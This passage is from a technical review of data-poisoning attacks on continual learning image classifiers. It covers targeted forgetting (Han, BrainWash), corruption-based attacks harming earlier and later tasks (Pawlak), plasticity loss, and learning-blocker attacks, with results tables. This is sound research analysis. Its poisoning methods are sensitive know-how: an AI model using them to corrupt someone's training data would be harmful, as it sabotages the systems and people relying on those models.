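All the poisoned columns use a 5% poisoning rate. Online EWC keeps one running set of importance values instead of a set for each task. The stand-in is a model that the attacker trains without knowing the victim's architecture. For EWC, the drop is within the error bars when the attacker uses a stand-in, and also when the poisoning rate is 1%, even if the attacker has the victim's model.

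PACOL did more damage with generative replay on the split digits, where accuracy on the first pair fell from 87.1% to 65.7%. It did much less on CIFAR-10 photographs, where poisoning 3% of the data lowered first-task accuracy from 78.3% to 76.3%. Even label flipping lowered it only to 71.9%. The large losses in this research come mostly from simple black-and-white images.

### Erasing one chosen task

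In 2022, Han and colleagues altered only the last of five tasks, aiming to erase one earlier task and leave the others intact. They trained a second network to add noise to the last task's images, changing each pixel by at most 0.2. They trained this network to raise the victim's error on the chosen task after a simulated round of training, which included the penalty the victim itself uses. Another term in the training objective kept the victim's answers on the other old tasks close to what they had been.

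The attack worked very well on digits with shuffled pixels. Under EWC, final accuracy on the first task was 90.3% in the clean run, 86.6% with random noise of the same maximum size and 60.1% after the attack. Under synaptic intelligence, the attack lowered it from 91.0% to 51.9%, while random noise did no harm. Accuracy on the poisoned task itself was still about 96%. Under EWC, average BWT on the tasks that were neither poisoned nor targeted was −0.013 in the clean run and −0.020 after the attack. When the attack was run without the term that protects those tasks, average BWT on them was −0.072, so some of the attack's precision came from that term.

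The attack was weaker and less precise on digits learned in pairs. It lowered EWC's accuracy on the second pair from 74.2% to 55.6%, but random noise alone lowered it to 64.6%. When Han and colleagues targeted the same pair under synaptic intelligence, its accuracy fell by about 5 points, while accuracy on the fourth pair, which they were trying to spare, fell by 14. They attribute the instability to strokes that different digits share, such as those of 1 and 7. If so, a direction with high curvature for one pair is likely to have high curvature for another, and the attack cannot damage only one of them. The results have no error bars, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

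The attack needs data from every earlier task, which an outside supplier would rarely have. In 2023, Kang and colleagues attacked generative replay, and Abbasi and colleagues released BrainWash, an attack on penalty methods that needs no data from earlier tasks.

### BrainWash

BrainWash first estimates the old data from the trained model by adjusting artificial images until the model confidently assigns them to a chosen old class. Extra terms keep the images smooth and make their internal features match averages that the network stored during training. BrainWash then searches for noise that, when added to the new task's images, makes training on them raise the error on the artificial images. Simulating a full training run for every candidate noise would take too much computation, so the method simulates one training step at a time. The simulation leaves out the victim's penalty, which the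 attacker does not know.

In a test with EWC on CIFAR-100, the attack worked about as well with estimated images as with real ones. It caused 28.8 points of forgetting with the estimated images and 28.2 with the real ones, compared with 5.2 without the attack. Cruder estimates, made without the extra terms, still led to 23.6 points of forgetting.

Abbasi and colleagues defined two versions of the attacker. The reckless attacker only maximizes forgetting. The cautious attacker also tries to keep accuracy high on clean images from the poisoned task, in case the trainer checks it. These two aims are in tension, and the second attacker is less cautious than its name implies.

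The experiments used CIFAR-100, miniImageNet (100 classes of larger photographs) and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes), with ten classes in every task. Each task had its own head, and the network was given each image's task at test time, so it could not confuse old classes with new ones the way Kang's unprotected network did. The forgetting therefore came from changes in the shared part of the network, whose features no longer fit the old heads.

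All five continual learning methods penalize changes to important weights. They are EWC; memory aware synapses (MAS), which rates weights by their effect on the network's outputs; Riemannian walk (RWALK), Chaudhry and colleagues' extension of EWC; and two newer methods, AFEC and ANCL, which try to leave more room for new learning. The table gives BWT in points. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the random noise was drawn uniformly within the same limits.

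| Dataset | Method | Clean | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | −5.2 | −12.2 | −24.7 | −29.1 |
| | AFEC | −2.9 | −14.4 | −24.2 | −24.6 |
| | ANCL | −0.1 | −3.6 | −6.2 | −30.4 |
| | MAS | −1.8 | −9.6 | −22.8 | −17.9 |
| | RWALK | −6.0 | −25.5 | −32.5 | −21.6 |
| miniImageNet | EWC | −3.9 | −14.6 | −27.9 | −34.4 |
| | AFEC | −1.3 | −15.1 | −27.6 | −38.2 |
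| | ANCL | −1.8 | −7.3 | −14.6 | −14.1 |
| | MAS | −6.7 | −18.8 | −39.8 | −38.4 |
| | RWALK | −5.6 | −22.6 | −21.4 | −27.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | EWC | −0.4 | −7.3 | −28.4 | −25.9 |
| | AFEC | −1.3 | −13.5 | −26.2 | −27.8 |
| | ANCL | −1.7 | −3.4 | −10.7 | −16.0 |
| | MAS | −1.1 | −8.0 | −25.5 | −28.0 |
| | RWALK | −14.1 | −29.8 | −33.5 | −33.3 |

For EWC on CIFAR-100, random noise caused 7.0 points more forgetting than the clean run, while the reckless attack caused 23.9 points more. Averaged over all fifteen rows, the extra forgetting was 10.1 points with random noise, 20.8 with the cautious attack and 23.5 with the reckless one. Random noise of this strength could therefore account for more than 40% of the reckless attack's average effect. With RWALK on CIFAR-100, random noise caused more forgetting than the reckless attack.

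The comparison may also slightly overstate BrainWash's advantage over uniform noise. Uniform noise is mostly well within its limits, while designed noise can reach the limit on every pixel, so the designed noise could be up to 1.7 times as large overall. A better control would randomly add or subtract the full 0.3 on each pixel.

The stronger evidence comes from a second set of runs, with the limit at 0.1. Random noise had almost no effect, raising average forgetting from 3.6 points to 3.7. The cautious attack raised it to 11.2 and the reckless attack to 14.2, and both caused more forgetting than random noise in all fifteen rows. The designed noise clearly did more damage than random noise of similar size, as the curvature account predicts.

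Much of the damage seems to occur even when an attack doesn't target old tasks. For EWC on CIFAR-100, Abbasi's team also tried three existing poisoning methods that don't use old data. These caused 19.4 to 22.9 points of forgetting, compared with 29.1 for BrainWash. After subtracting the forgetting in the clean run, their effect was about 60% to 75% of BrainWash's. Learning from badly corrupted data seems to disturb the shared features a good deal, whichever tasks use them.

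Some of this disturbance may come from the networks' batch normalization layers rather than from changes to the weights that EWC protects. These layers keep running averages of the features passing through them. If training on noisy images shifted those averages, performance on old tasks could suffer even if no weight changed. The experiments don't separate this effect from the effect of weight changes.

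### When caution caused more forgetting

The cautious attack caused more forgetting than the reckless one in six of the fifteen rows above. Three of the gaps are 1.4 points or less. The others are 10.9 points (RWALK on CIFAR-100), 4.9 (MAS on CIFAR-100) and 2.5 (EWC on Tiny ImageNet). With the 0.1 limit, the same reversal appeared in three more rows.

If the optimization works as intended, a reckless attacker should do at least as well as a cautious one, because it can use any noise the cautious one would choose. Where it does worse, either the search missed better noise, or noise that did well in the simulation did less well in the victim's real training, which runs for many steps and includes a penalty. The table has no error bars, so chance could explain the smaller gaps.

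Nor did caution always protect the poisoned task. In the same runs, the accuracy on clean test images from that task was, in percent:

| Dataset | Method | Clean | Random noise | Cautious | Reckless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | EWC | 68.3 | 57.5 | 42.2 | 25.5 |
| | AFEC | 65.6 | 52.4 | 49.0 | 36.9 |
| | ANCL | 81.5 | 68.5 | 53.8 | 44.3 |
| | MAS | 62.6 | 67.5 | 50.7 | 45.0 |
| | RWALK | 70.1 | 48.8 | 47.0 | 53.5 |
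| miniImageNet | EWC | 56.8 | 58.0 | 32.2 | 22.5 |
| | AFEC | 53.3 | 37.9 | 22.8 | 13.2 |
| | ANCL | 74.5 | 59.0 | 38.0 | 21.4 |
| | MAS | 54.6 | 48.8 | 22.6 | 16.4 |
| | RWALK | 66.3 | 38.0 | 37.4 | 22.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | EWC | 53.0 | 44.6 | 11.6 | 16.2 |
| | AFEC | 51.6 | 34.0 | 15.0 | 14.8 |
| | ANCL | 73.4 | 51.8 | 37.2 | 22.8 |
| | MAS | 59.4 | 46.8 | 37.8 | 22.6 |
| | RWALK | 40.6 | 21.2 | 26.6 | 25.8 |

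On average, accuracy on the poisoned task was 62.1% in the clean runs, 34.9% after the cautious attack and 26.9% after the reckless one. With EWC on Tiny ImageNet, accuracy fell to 11.6% after the cautious attack, close to the 10% expected from guessing and lower than the 16.2% after the reckless attack. A trainer with clean test images for the new task would probably notice the drop. With the limit at 0.1, accuracy for EWC on CIFAR-100 fell only from 68.3% to 58.8%, which is easier to miss, but the attack then added only 4.3 points of forgetting. Li and Ditzler's gradient matching was harder to detect because it caused almost no loss of accuracy on the poisoned tasks, but it needed the old task's data and was tested on simpler images.

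Abbasi and colleagues published BrainWash at a computer vision conference in 2024, and it became a standard reference for attacks on what a model has already learned. BrainWash poisons the last task, even in its tests of other penalty strengths and sequence lengths, so no training follows the poison and the damage at poisoning time is also the final damage. Han's attack has the same limit. Li and Ditzler poisoned every task after the targeted one, and Liu and Ditzler poisoned the last two, so their sequences had no clean tasks after the poison either. None of these experiments could show whether clean training repairs the old skills, or whether the damaged network still learns new tasks as well as before. Pawlak and colleagues put clean tasks after the poisoned one in 2025, and in 2026 Kluss and Bunzel targeted the learning of those later tasks.

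## One poisoned task that harms both earlier and later tasks

Pawlak and colleagues placed clean tasks after the poisoned one so that they could measure the damage to both earlier and later tasks, which they say nobody had done before. Their attacker supplies the data for one task without seeing the model or any other task, and doesn't know when the trainer will use that data.

The attacker has too little information to design noise against a particular network, as BrainWash does, so the attack instead uses ordinary image corruptions such as blur and pixelation. These come from CIFAR-C, a set that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 to test trained networks on poor images. The labels stay correct, so a blurred image of a cat is still labeled as a cat.

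### The four attacks

The simplest attack, BASE, applies one corruption, such as blur, to every image in the task. BAIT applies it to every image in half of the classes and leaves the other half clean. The blur then separates the corrupted classes from the clean ones, so a network can lower its error by detecting blur instead of learning what the objects look like. BASE doesn't create this shortcut because it blurs all the images alike.

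MULTIBASE and MULTIBAIT corrupt the same classes as BASE and BAIT but spread several corruptions among them. The shares below are for CIFAR-100:

| Attack | Classes corrupted | Corruptions | Share of all training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BASE | All 10 in the task | 1 | 10% |
| BAIT | 5 of 10 | 1 | 5% |
| MULTIBASE | All 10 in the task | 5 | 10% |
| MULTIBAIT | 5 of 10 | 5 | 5% |

The main experiments used the class-incremental setting and a small convolutional network, ResNet-32. On CIFAR-10, the attacker poisoned the third of five tasks, each with two classes. On CIFAR-100, the attacker poisoned the fourth of six tasks, after a first task of 50 classes and two tasks of ten classes each. The single-corruption attack used Gaussian blur, and the other two attacks added noise, a change in contrast, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each result is an average over five runs with different random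 seeds.

In the table, the clean rows give final accuracy in percent, and the other rows give the change from it in points. (Five of the earlier-task changes on CIFAR-100 are worked out from the other columns and could be off by 0.1 or 0.2.)

| Method and dataset | Attack | Earlier tasks | Poisoned task | Later tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LwF, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 62.3 | 50.2 | 63.9 | 60.5 |
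| | BASE | −3.2 | −10.3 | +1.5 | −2.7 |
| | BAIT | −18.5 | −8.3 | −13.7 | −14.5 |
| LwF, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 30.6 | 61.7 | 69.7 | 48.8 |
| | BASE | −13.3 | −16.2 | −1.1 | −9.7 |
| | BAIT | −7.1 | −17.4 | −7.4 | −8.9 |
| | MULTIBASE | −3.2 | −33.0 | −3.6 | −8.3 |
| | MULTIBAIT | −3.5 | −14.4 | −4.4 | −5.6 |
| EWC, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 11.6 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 18.2 |
| | BASE | +3.4 | −15.8 | +5.5 | +0.4 |
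| | BAIT | −7.9 | −3.3 | +0.9 | −3.4 |
| EWC, CIFAR-100 | Clean | 17.8 | 35.9 | 57.2 | 33.9 |
| | BASE | +1.2 | −10.3 | +0.2 | −1.0 |
| | BAIT | +0.4 | −13.5 | −0.4 | −2.1 |
| | MULTIBASE | +0.2 | −22.8 | +1.7 | −3.1 |
| | MULTIBAIT | −0.3 | −10.8 | −0.6 | −2.1 |

With LwF on CIFAR-100, BASE and BAIT lower overall accuracy (the unweighted mean over all six tasks) by almost the same amount, but BAIT harms the later tasks more and the earlier tasks less. BASE lowers overall accuracy by 9.7 points, of which about 6.7 come from the three earlier tasks and only 0.4 from the two later ones. BAIT lowers it by 8.9 points, of which about 3.6 come from the earlier tasks and 2.5 from the later ones.

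BAIT was far more damaging on CIFAR-10. Earlier tasks lost 18.5 points and later tasks lost 13.7, while the poisoned task lost only 8.3. A trainer who tested only the poisoned task would therefore have underestimated the damage.

BAIT did more total harm than BASE in every CIFAR-10 comparison, and more harm to later tasks on CIFAR-100 under LwF. On CIFAR-100, however, BASE harmed earlier tasks nearly twice as much as BAIT did, and it also did slightly more harm overall. Pawlak and colleagues conclude that BAIT is the stronger attack, even though it needs only half as many corrupted images.

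### Later tasks are not always harmed

The harm to later tasks depends heavily on the method and the attack. With EWC, later-task accuracy rose in four of the six attacks and fell by at most 0.6 points in the others. EWC's low accuracy doesn't explain the lack of harm, at least on CIFAR-100, where later-task accuracy ended at 57.2% in the clean run and could have fallen much further.

The harm doesn't always appear under LwF either. BASE raised later-task accuracy by 1.5 points on CIFAR-10 and lowered it by 1.1 points on CIFAR-100. Pawlak and colleagues don't report how much the five runs varied, so neither number is good evidence of a real effect. In their discussion, they describe all the changes under LwF as negative, overlooking the 1.5-point rise.

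If only drops of more than two points count as harm, four of the twelve poisoned runs in the table harmed both earlier and later tasks. All four used LwF. Three more harmed only earlier tasks, and none harmed only later tasks.

The pattern under LwF seems real, because it also appeared with a related method, learning without memorizing (LwM). LwM adds a second penalty that keeps the network's attention on the same parts of an image as before. BAIT lowered its later-task accuracy by 12.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.0 on CIFAR-100, while BASE changed it by +1.7 and −0.7 points, respectively. But LwM, like LwF, trains the new model to match a saved copy's outputs, so its results provide little evidence about methods that work differently.

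One poisoned task can harm both earlier and later tasks, but the study's evidence comes from methods that rely on the outputs of a saved copy of the model, and mostly from attacks that corrupt only half of the poisoned task's classes. It therefore supports a narrower claim than the abstract's, which is that these attacks strongly disrupt both stability and plasticity.

### Joint training as a control

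Pawlak and colleagues also trained on all the tasks at once, with the same corrupted images included, to test whether those images harm a network regardless of training order. On CIFAR-10, BASE then lowered final accuracy on the poisoned pair from 93.6% to 0.1%, but accuracy on the earlier and later tasks did not fall.

BAIT left the poisoned pair at 46.2%, about half of its clean accuracy. That is what one would expect if the network lost the blurred class entirely and kept the other one. On CIFAR-100, too, BAIT cut accuracy on the poisoned task roughly in half, from 71.3% to 36.0%. None of the four attacks changed accuracy on the later CIFAR-100 classes by more than 0.6 points. (The table also gives 0.3% for the poisoned CIFAR-10 pair under BAIT when joint training covered only the first three tasks. That is probably an error, since one of the two classes was clean.)

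So the same images that harmed other classes in sequential training did almost no harm to them in joint training. Joint training always includes sharp photographs of all the other classes. If learning from the blurred images makes the network misclassify these sharp ones, its error rises and training corrects the mistake. Sequential training without stored examples doesn't make this correction for the earlier classes.

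The two kinds of training also differ in other ways, including LwF's penalty and the weights each task starts from. But further tests support the explanation, because storing 2,000 old examples also stopped the damage from spreading.

The network did much better on the poisoned task when trained in sequence than in joint training. With BASE on CIFAR-10, LwF ended at 39.9% on that task, compared with 0.1% for joint training. In joint training, the network can pick out the poisoned pair by blur alone. When it trains only on blurred images, it has to use the shapes that survive the blur, and some of what it learns carries over to sharp images.

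Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, found a similar contrast without an attacker. They built image tasks with misleading cues that could change from one task to the next. In general, joint training could easily ignore these cues, while sequential training had more trouble avoiding them. This only partly matches Pawlak's control, where joint training relied on the blur completely but the damage stayed within the blurred classes.

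### Why corrupting half the classes can do more damage

Pawlak and colleagues suggest that BAIT hurts later tasks more because the network learns a false connection between the corruption and the classes. They present this as a hypothesis and do not test it directly.

The general mechanism is plausible. *Diagnosing Shortcut-Induced Rigidity in Continual Learning* (2025) describes how an easy but misleading cue can speed up learning while weakening the gradients that would teach a network more useful features. Once blur alone gives the right answer, the error is already low, so further training does little to improve how well the network recognizes shapes.

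The study also reports confusion matrices, which show how often the network gives each label to images of each class. In one CIFAR-10 run, BAIT corrupted class 4 and left class 5 clean. By the end of training, the network almost never predicted class 4 and labeled far too many images of other classes as class 5.

The shortcut would produce this result. During the poisoned task, the rule "blurred means 4, sharp means 5" is always right. At test time all the images are sharp, so a model using the rule would label images from any task as 5.

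EWC's results just after training on the poisoned pair also fit this explanation. BAIT raised accuracy on that pair from 34.3% to 40.6%, while accuracy on the earlier pairs fell from 22.2% to 6.3%. A network that classifies most sharp images as class 5 would do very well on one of the two new classes and badly on nearly all the others.

The shortcut is also less useful in a task with more classes. Detecting blur is enough to tell two classes apart, but with ten it only narrows the choice to five, so the network still has to learn something about the objects. Under LwF, the later tasks lost 13.7 points with BAIT on CIFAR-10 (two classes in the poisoned task), 7.4 on CIFAR-100 (ten classes) and 3.9 on Tiny ImageNet (20 classes). On Tiny ImageNet, BASE harmed the later tasks more than BAIT did. The datasets differ in many other ways, so the trend across them is only suggestive.

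### How LwF could pass the shortcut on

LwF's protection against forgetting may carry the shortcut into later tasks. When the next task begins, LwF trains the new model to imitate a saved copy of the poisoned model. The new photographs are all sharp, so the copy would probably give class 5 a high score on many of them. The new model would learn to keep that score high while also learning the right label.

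EWC has no such step. It also forgets more, so the network may forget the shortcut along with other things it learned. In the clean CIFAR-100 runs, accuracy on the fourth task later fell by 46 points under EWC and by 17 under LwF.

The same step may explain why BASE harmed earlier CIFAR-100 tasks so much under LwF but not under EWC. Under BASE, LwF rehearses the old outputs only on blurred photographs, which may do little to preserve the network's answers on sharp ones. Under BAIT, half of the photographs are still sharp, and the earlier tasks lost about half as much. On CIFAR-10, BAIT harmed earlier tasks more than BASE did, perhaps because the pull toward class 5 outweighed the benefit of the sharp photographs.

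If this account is right, the network could learn a later class normally and still label many of its images 5. Some of the harm to later tasks may therefore not be a loss of plasticity. The published accuracies aren't enough to determine this without scores for later tasks when first learned, or scores within each task.

### Evidence from a study of biased data

A network can also carry a shortcut into later tasks through its features. Lee, Jung and Moon split CIFAR-100 into tasks of ten classes and made color a misleading cue (*Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation*, 2023). In a biased task, half the classes had mostly grayscale training images and the other half had mostly color ones. In the most biased version, "mostly" meant 99% of each class's images. In a balanced task, each class had equal numbers of grayscale and color images.

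They trained networks on a biased task followed by a balanced one. To measure reliance on color, they took test images that each network had classified correctly, switched them between color and grayscale, and counted how many it then got wrong. Networks that had started with the biased task made more of these errors on the second task than networks that had started with a balanced one.

Continual learning methods, including LwF and EWC, mostly strengthened this effect compared with ordinary training. The effect also grew as a method was adjusted to favor stability. When the biased task came second, the reliance on color spread back to the first task, more so when the method favored plasticity.

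Each of these tasks had its own head, so the network couldn't give images from one task labels from another, as it could in Pawlak's experiments. The bias must have spread through the part of the network that all the tasks shared.

This supports the idea that BAIT leaves a lasting shortcut, but it doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy on later tasks. In the study by Lee and colleagues, the second task still contained both grayscale and color images, so a network that relied on color could misclassify them. In Pawlak's later tasks, all the images were sharp in both training and testing. A feature that detects blur would respond in the same way to all of them, so it couldn't make the network confuse one later class with another. It could still lower accuracy by taking the place of more useful features, or by making the network more likely to assign images to an old class.

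### The representation doesn't collapse

Pawlak and colleagues reject another possible explanation, that the poisoned task ruins the network's internal representation of images so that it can no longer distinguish between them. They base this on t-SNE plots of the network's outputs for clean test images. These plots show each image as a point on a flat map, with images that have similar outputs placed close together. If the network could no longer distinguish between images, the classes would merge into one cloud.

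In the runs with BAIT on CIFAR-10, the poisoned model placed some clean images among the wrong classes, but the classes did not merge. These errors carried over into later tasks and slightly distorted the boundaries between classes there. This is consistent with a network that still separates images fairly well but has some boundaries in the wrong places.

The plots are decent evidence against a total collapse, but a partial one is still possible. A t-SNE plot mainly preserves which points are neighbors, and the distances between clusters mean little. A network could lose much useful detail and still produce separate clusters.

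### Why mixing corruptions usually weakens the attack

Pawlak and colleagues also found that using more kinds of corruption on the same number of classes generally weakened the attack. On CIFAR-100 under LwF, switching from BAIT to MULTIBAIT reduced the loss on earlier tasks from 7.1 to 3.5 points and the loss on later tasks from 7.4 to 4.4 points.

The paper doesn't discuss one exception. Under LwF, MULTIBASE lowered performance on later tasks by 3.6 points, compared with 1.1 for BASE. Under LwM the gap was wider, at 4.9 points compared with 0.7. The bait hypothesis could explain this. MULTIBASE also contains a shortcut, because its five corruptions are spread evenly over ten classes and each one marks just two. This shortcut may be more useful than BAIT's, since it narrows the choice from ten classes to two.

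MULTIBAIT did less harm to later tasks than BAIT, but by this reasoning it should have done more, because each of its five corruptions marks a single class. Blur may be more damaging than the other four corruptions. The tables compare blur alone with a mixture in which only a fifth of the corrupted classes are blurred, so we can't tell whether the difference comes from the number of corruptions or from which ones were used. A fairer test would compare the mixture with the average result from using each of the five corruptions alone.

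### Severity and the poisoned share

Each corruption has five levels of severity. With BAIT on CIFAR-100 under LwF, the lowest level had almost no effect beyond slightly lowering accuracy on the poisoned task. Pawlak and colleagues compare this level to augmentation, the mild distortions that trainers often add to make a network more robust. As severity increased, accuracy fell on the earlier, poisoned and later tasks. By choosing the severity, an attacker can therefore trade damage against the risk of detection, since heavier blur is easier to notice.

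BAIT reaches its full strength when the attacker corrupts every image in half of the task's classes, which amounts to 5% of the CIFAR-100 training set. The attack is much less effective when only 80% of the images in those classes are corrupted, or 4% of the training set.

Tests that varied both the severity of the corruption and the share of images corrupted showed the same pattern for BASE and BAIT. Accuracy fell even at lower severities when the attacker corrupted at least 90% of the images in each chosen class, but with smaller shares the loss was negligible even at the highest severity.

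This is probably because a few clean images are enough to stop the network from relying on the shortcut. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so corrupting 80% leaves about 100 sharp ones in each corrupted class. If the network assigns every sharp image to an uncorrupted class, it gets all of these wrong. Detecting blur still puts 90% of the images in the correct half of the classes, but training on the remaining errors pushes the network to learn what the corrupted classes look like when sharp.

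BASE involves no such shortcut for the sharp images to break, but they would still show the network what the new classes normally look like. Under LwF, they would also help preserve the old outputs on sharp images.

*Complexity Matters* (2024) reports a similar threshold in a synthetic learning problem with a misleading cue. The strength of the cue made little difference until it reached 0.8, after which the network needed noticeably more training. The experiment measured training time rather than damage to other tasks, so the similar numbers may be a coincidence. It does suggest that a false cue can have little effect on a network when it is fairly reliable but a strong effect when it is almost perfect.

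This seriously limits the attacker, because corrupting fewer images to make the attack less visible removes most of its effect. A trainer who can add even a modest number of clean photographs of the corrupted classes therefore has a good chance of preventing most of the damage.

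## Attacks aimed at the learning of later tasks

Pawlak's attacker knew nothing about the later tasks, so any harm to them was a side effect. An attacker who knows the later tasks can instead pick one, the victim task, and try to stop the model from learning it. For example, if a network learns the ten digits one at a time, an attacker who supplies the 2s might try to keep it from learning the 9s.

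The attacker could create a conflict between labels. If the poisoned task contains pictures of 9s labeled "2", and the trainer stores some of them for replay, the network will later train on 9s labeled both "2" and "9". LwF could produce the same conflict without storing any pictures, because the saved copy of the network would classify the new 9s as 2s and the new model would be trained to match its outputs.

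Poison could also tie features that a later task needs to the wrong class. For example, it might teach the network to treat the loop and tail of a 9 as evidence for "2". The later data is consistent, but training has to undo that link before the network can use those features to recognize 9s.

A stability penalty could keep the weights from changing enough to learn the 9s. Poison could cause this by moving the weights far from any good solution for the 9s, or by making EWC protect the wrong weights.

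Finally, the network could have become worse at learning anything, 9s included. This happens to networks that nobody has attacked.

### Ordinary loss of plasticity

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on thousands of small tasks built from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Each task was to tell two classes apart, such as cats and houses, and the difficulty stayed the same. Networks reached up to 88% accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear model, which has no hidden layers, and sometimes worse.

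In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100, adding five classes at a time. The network kept training on the old classes, so forgetting could not explain a decline. They compared it with networks trained from scratch on the same classes. Earlier training helped at first, but after 40 classes the network fell behind, and with all 100 classes its accuracy was about 5% lower. Many of its units had become almost inactive, and the units' combined output was less varied. Continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units prevented the decline.

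Inactive units are not a reliable sign of the problem, though. When Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tested language models on Vietnamese, their 12-million-parameter model kept getting worse at learning the language after the fifth cycle, even though its share of inactive units stopped rising. Large weights, another suspected cause, were no more reliable as a sign. In the 53-million-parameter model, the weights grew steadily through the first seven cycles while the model got better at learning Vietnamese.

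This kind of decline usually takes a long time. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve for when it begins,

$$T=1.3\times10^{-5}\,P^{0.8269}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters, leaving out the word embeddings, and $T$ is the number of tasks. It gives about 5 of their 5-billion-token tasks for the smallest model and 138 for the largest.

In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) trained a four-layer network on a series of tasks, each with new random labels for MNIST digits. The network's accuracy on its training data fell from 100% to chance level after 50 tasks. When they blended each set of labels into the next in small steps, most of this drop disappeared, so abrupt changes seem to cause much of it.

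Those results make it unlikely that one poisoned task in a sequence of five or ten would similarly damage a network's ability to fit new tasks. Every task in the MNIST experiment had completely random labels, and the network could still fit new ones for roughly the first 20. But learning also requires generalizing to new data. Liu and Mou treat this ability as a separate aspect of plasticity, and *FIRE* (Han, Park and colleagues, 2026) lists noisy labels among the factors that can damage it. Poison designed to block learning might also do more harm than random labels.

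### When only some tasks become hard to learn

A network can fail on one task and still learn the next. In *Reset & Distill*, Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot arm with two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both algorithms could learn a task called push-wall from scratch. After training on another task, sweep-into, both failed at push-wall completely, even though no penalty or frozen weights restricted learning. Both then did much better on a third task, window-close.

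A general loss of plasticity would have hurt the third task as well. Four published remedies for such loss also left success on push-wall far below the level reached by training from scratch. In 780 further runs on pairs of tasks, the harm depended on which tasks came first and second and on the learning algorithm. Ahn and colleagues call this negative transfer. No attacker was involved, but an attacker aiming at one victim task would want this sort of effect.

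It is also easy to miss with a general health check. Wang, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, define trainability on a task as the share of its loss that $k$ training steps remove:

$$G^{(k)}=\frac{\mathcal L(\theta)-\mathbb E[\mathcal L(\theta_k)]}{\mathcal L(\theta)}$$

They then construct a network that looks healthy but has a trainability of zero. There are 100 possible inputs. The hidden units give independent responses to 98 of them and no response to the other two, and all the output weights are zero. The rank of the representation, a common measure of how varied a network's features are, is 98 out of 100. The task is to output 1 for one of the two ignored inputs, −1 for the other, and 0 for everything else. The network is already correct on the 98 inputs and receives no gradient from the other two, so it never improves. A suitable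 randomly initialized network removes nearly all the loss in one step.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the example is artificial, but the lesson applies to poisoning. A measure that ignores the victim task's labels can't show whether the network can learn that task.

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, trace some task-specific loss to the output layer. This layer has one row of weights for each possible answer. If a network should have said "truck" but leaned toward "ship", the correction that reaches the earlier layers is roughly the truck row minus the ship row. If the two rows are almost identical, hardly any correction gets through, however large the error. Ren and colleagues measure this with

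$$R=\mathbb E\left[\frac{\|W^\top g\|^2}{\|g\|^2}\right]$$

where $W$ is the output layer and $g$ is the error signal, equal to the correct answer minus the predicted probabilities.

After language models were trained on about 100 million tokens of medical text, $R$ fell for mathematics, programming and general questions, and the models learned all three more slowly. Neither change appeared for medical text. Putting the original output layer back before the new training recovered part of the lost ability, and tended to help more where $R$ had fallen further (rank correlation 0.83). Restoring the last four layers as well helped only slightly more.

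### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter could adapt these tests to poisoning by copying the clean and poisoned models just before the victim task and training the copies under different conditions:

| Possible cause | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Conflicting labels | The victim task recovers when the trainer deletes the poisoned examples from the replay store, or drops the saved copy's outputs |
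| Committed features | The poisoned model learns an unrelated task normally but has trouble with the victim task, even without a penalty or old examples |
| Stability penalty | The victim task recovers when the copy trains without the penalty |
| General loss of trainability | The poisoned model learns many different new tasks more slowly than the clean one |

Swapping in the clean model's output layer would then show whether the damage is in that layer or in earlier ones. The tests could reveal more than one problem, since the same poison can create both conflicting labels and bad features. Nobody seems to have run this set of tests on a poisoned model, which limits what we can conclude from the one study of attacks aimed directly at later tasks.

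### Kluss and Bunzel's learning blockers

Kluss and Bunzel use the term "learning blocker" for poison that makes the current task or a later one harder to learn. If it also causes forgetting, they call the result catastrophic learning. They propose six attacks:

| Attack | What the attacker alters | Is the victim task's own data clean? |
|---|---|---|
| Label-Exchange | Gives images in an earlier task the victim class's label | Yes |
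| Full-Tensor-Exchange | Replaces images in an earlier task with images of the victim class, keeping the old label | Yes |
| Attraction-Preceding | Slightly changes images in the task before the victim so that a network rates them closer to the victim class | Yes |
| Repulsion-Preceding | Changes those images so that a network rates them further from the victim class | Yes |
| Attraction-Coincident | Slightly changes the victim's own images so that a network rates them closer to the previous class | No |
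| Repulsion-Coincident | Changes the victim's own images so that a network rates them further from the previous class | No |

The last column is the most relevant to later learning. In the two coincident attacks, the poisoned task is also the victim task, so only the other four attacks can show that damage carries over from a poisoned task to a clean one.

The attraction and repulsion attacks use projected gradient descent, which changes an image in small steps while keeping the total change within a limit. For the preceding versions, the attacker first trains a copy of the model on the poisoned task and then on the victim task. The attraction attack looks for the altered image

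$$\tilde x=\arg\min_{\|x'-x\|_2\le 6}\mathcal L(x',y_{\text{victim}})$$

where $x$ is an original image from the poisoned task and $\mathcal L$ is the copy's error if the victim's label were correct. The idea is that the two classes end up close together in the network's features and become hard to separate.

Repulsion replaces the minimum with a maximum. Kluss and Bunzel expect that the network will then need a larger change to its weights, which its protection against forgetting will resist. But their equations use the same gradient steps toward the target label in both cases, and differ only in which of the resulting images the attacker keeps. If the code does the same, the repulsion attacks may not push images away very effectively.

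The methods they tested are also an odd match for this idea, since none penalizes changes to important weights as EWC does. iCaRL stores examples and also trains the new model to match old outputs. ER-ACE replays stored examples but calculates the error on old and new data differently, to reduce the bias toward the newest task. DER learns each task with a new feature extractor, which has no old knowledge to protect. (The abbreviation DER also stands for dark experience replay, a different method.)

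### How they tested the attacks

Kluss and Bunzel treated each of the ten classes in MNIST and CIFAR-10 as its own task. On MNIST, they ran only the two exchange attacks, and only against iCaRL, but they tried many distances between the poisoned and victim tasks. On CIFAR-10, they ran all six attacks against all three methods, always with neighboring tasks.

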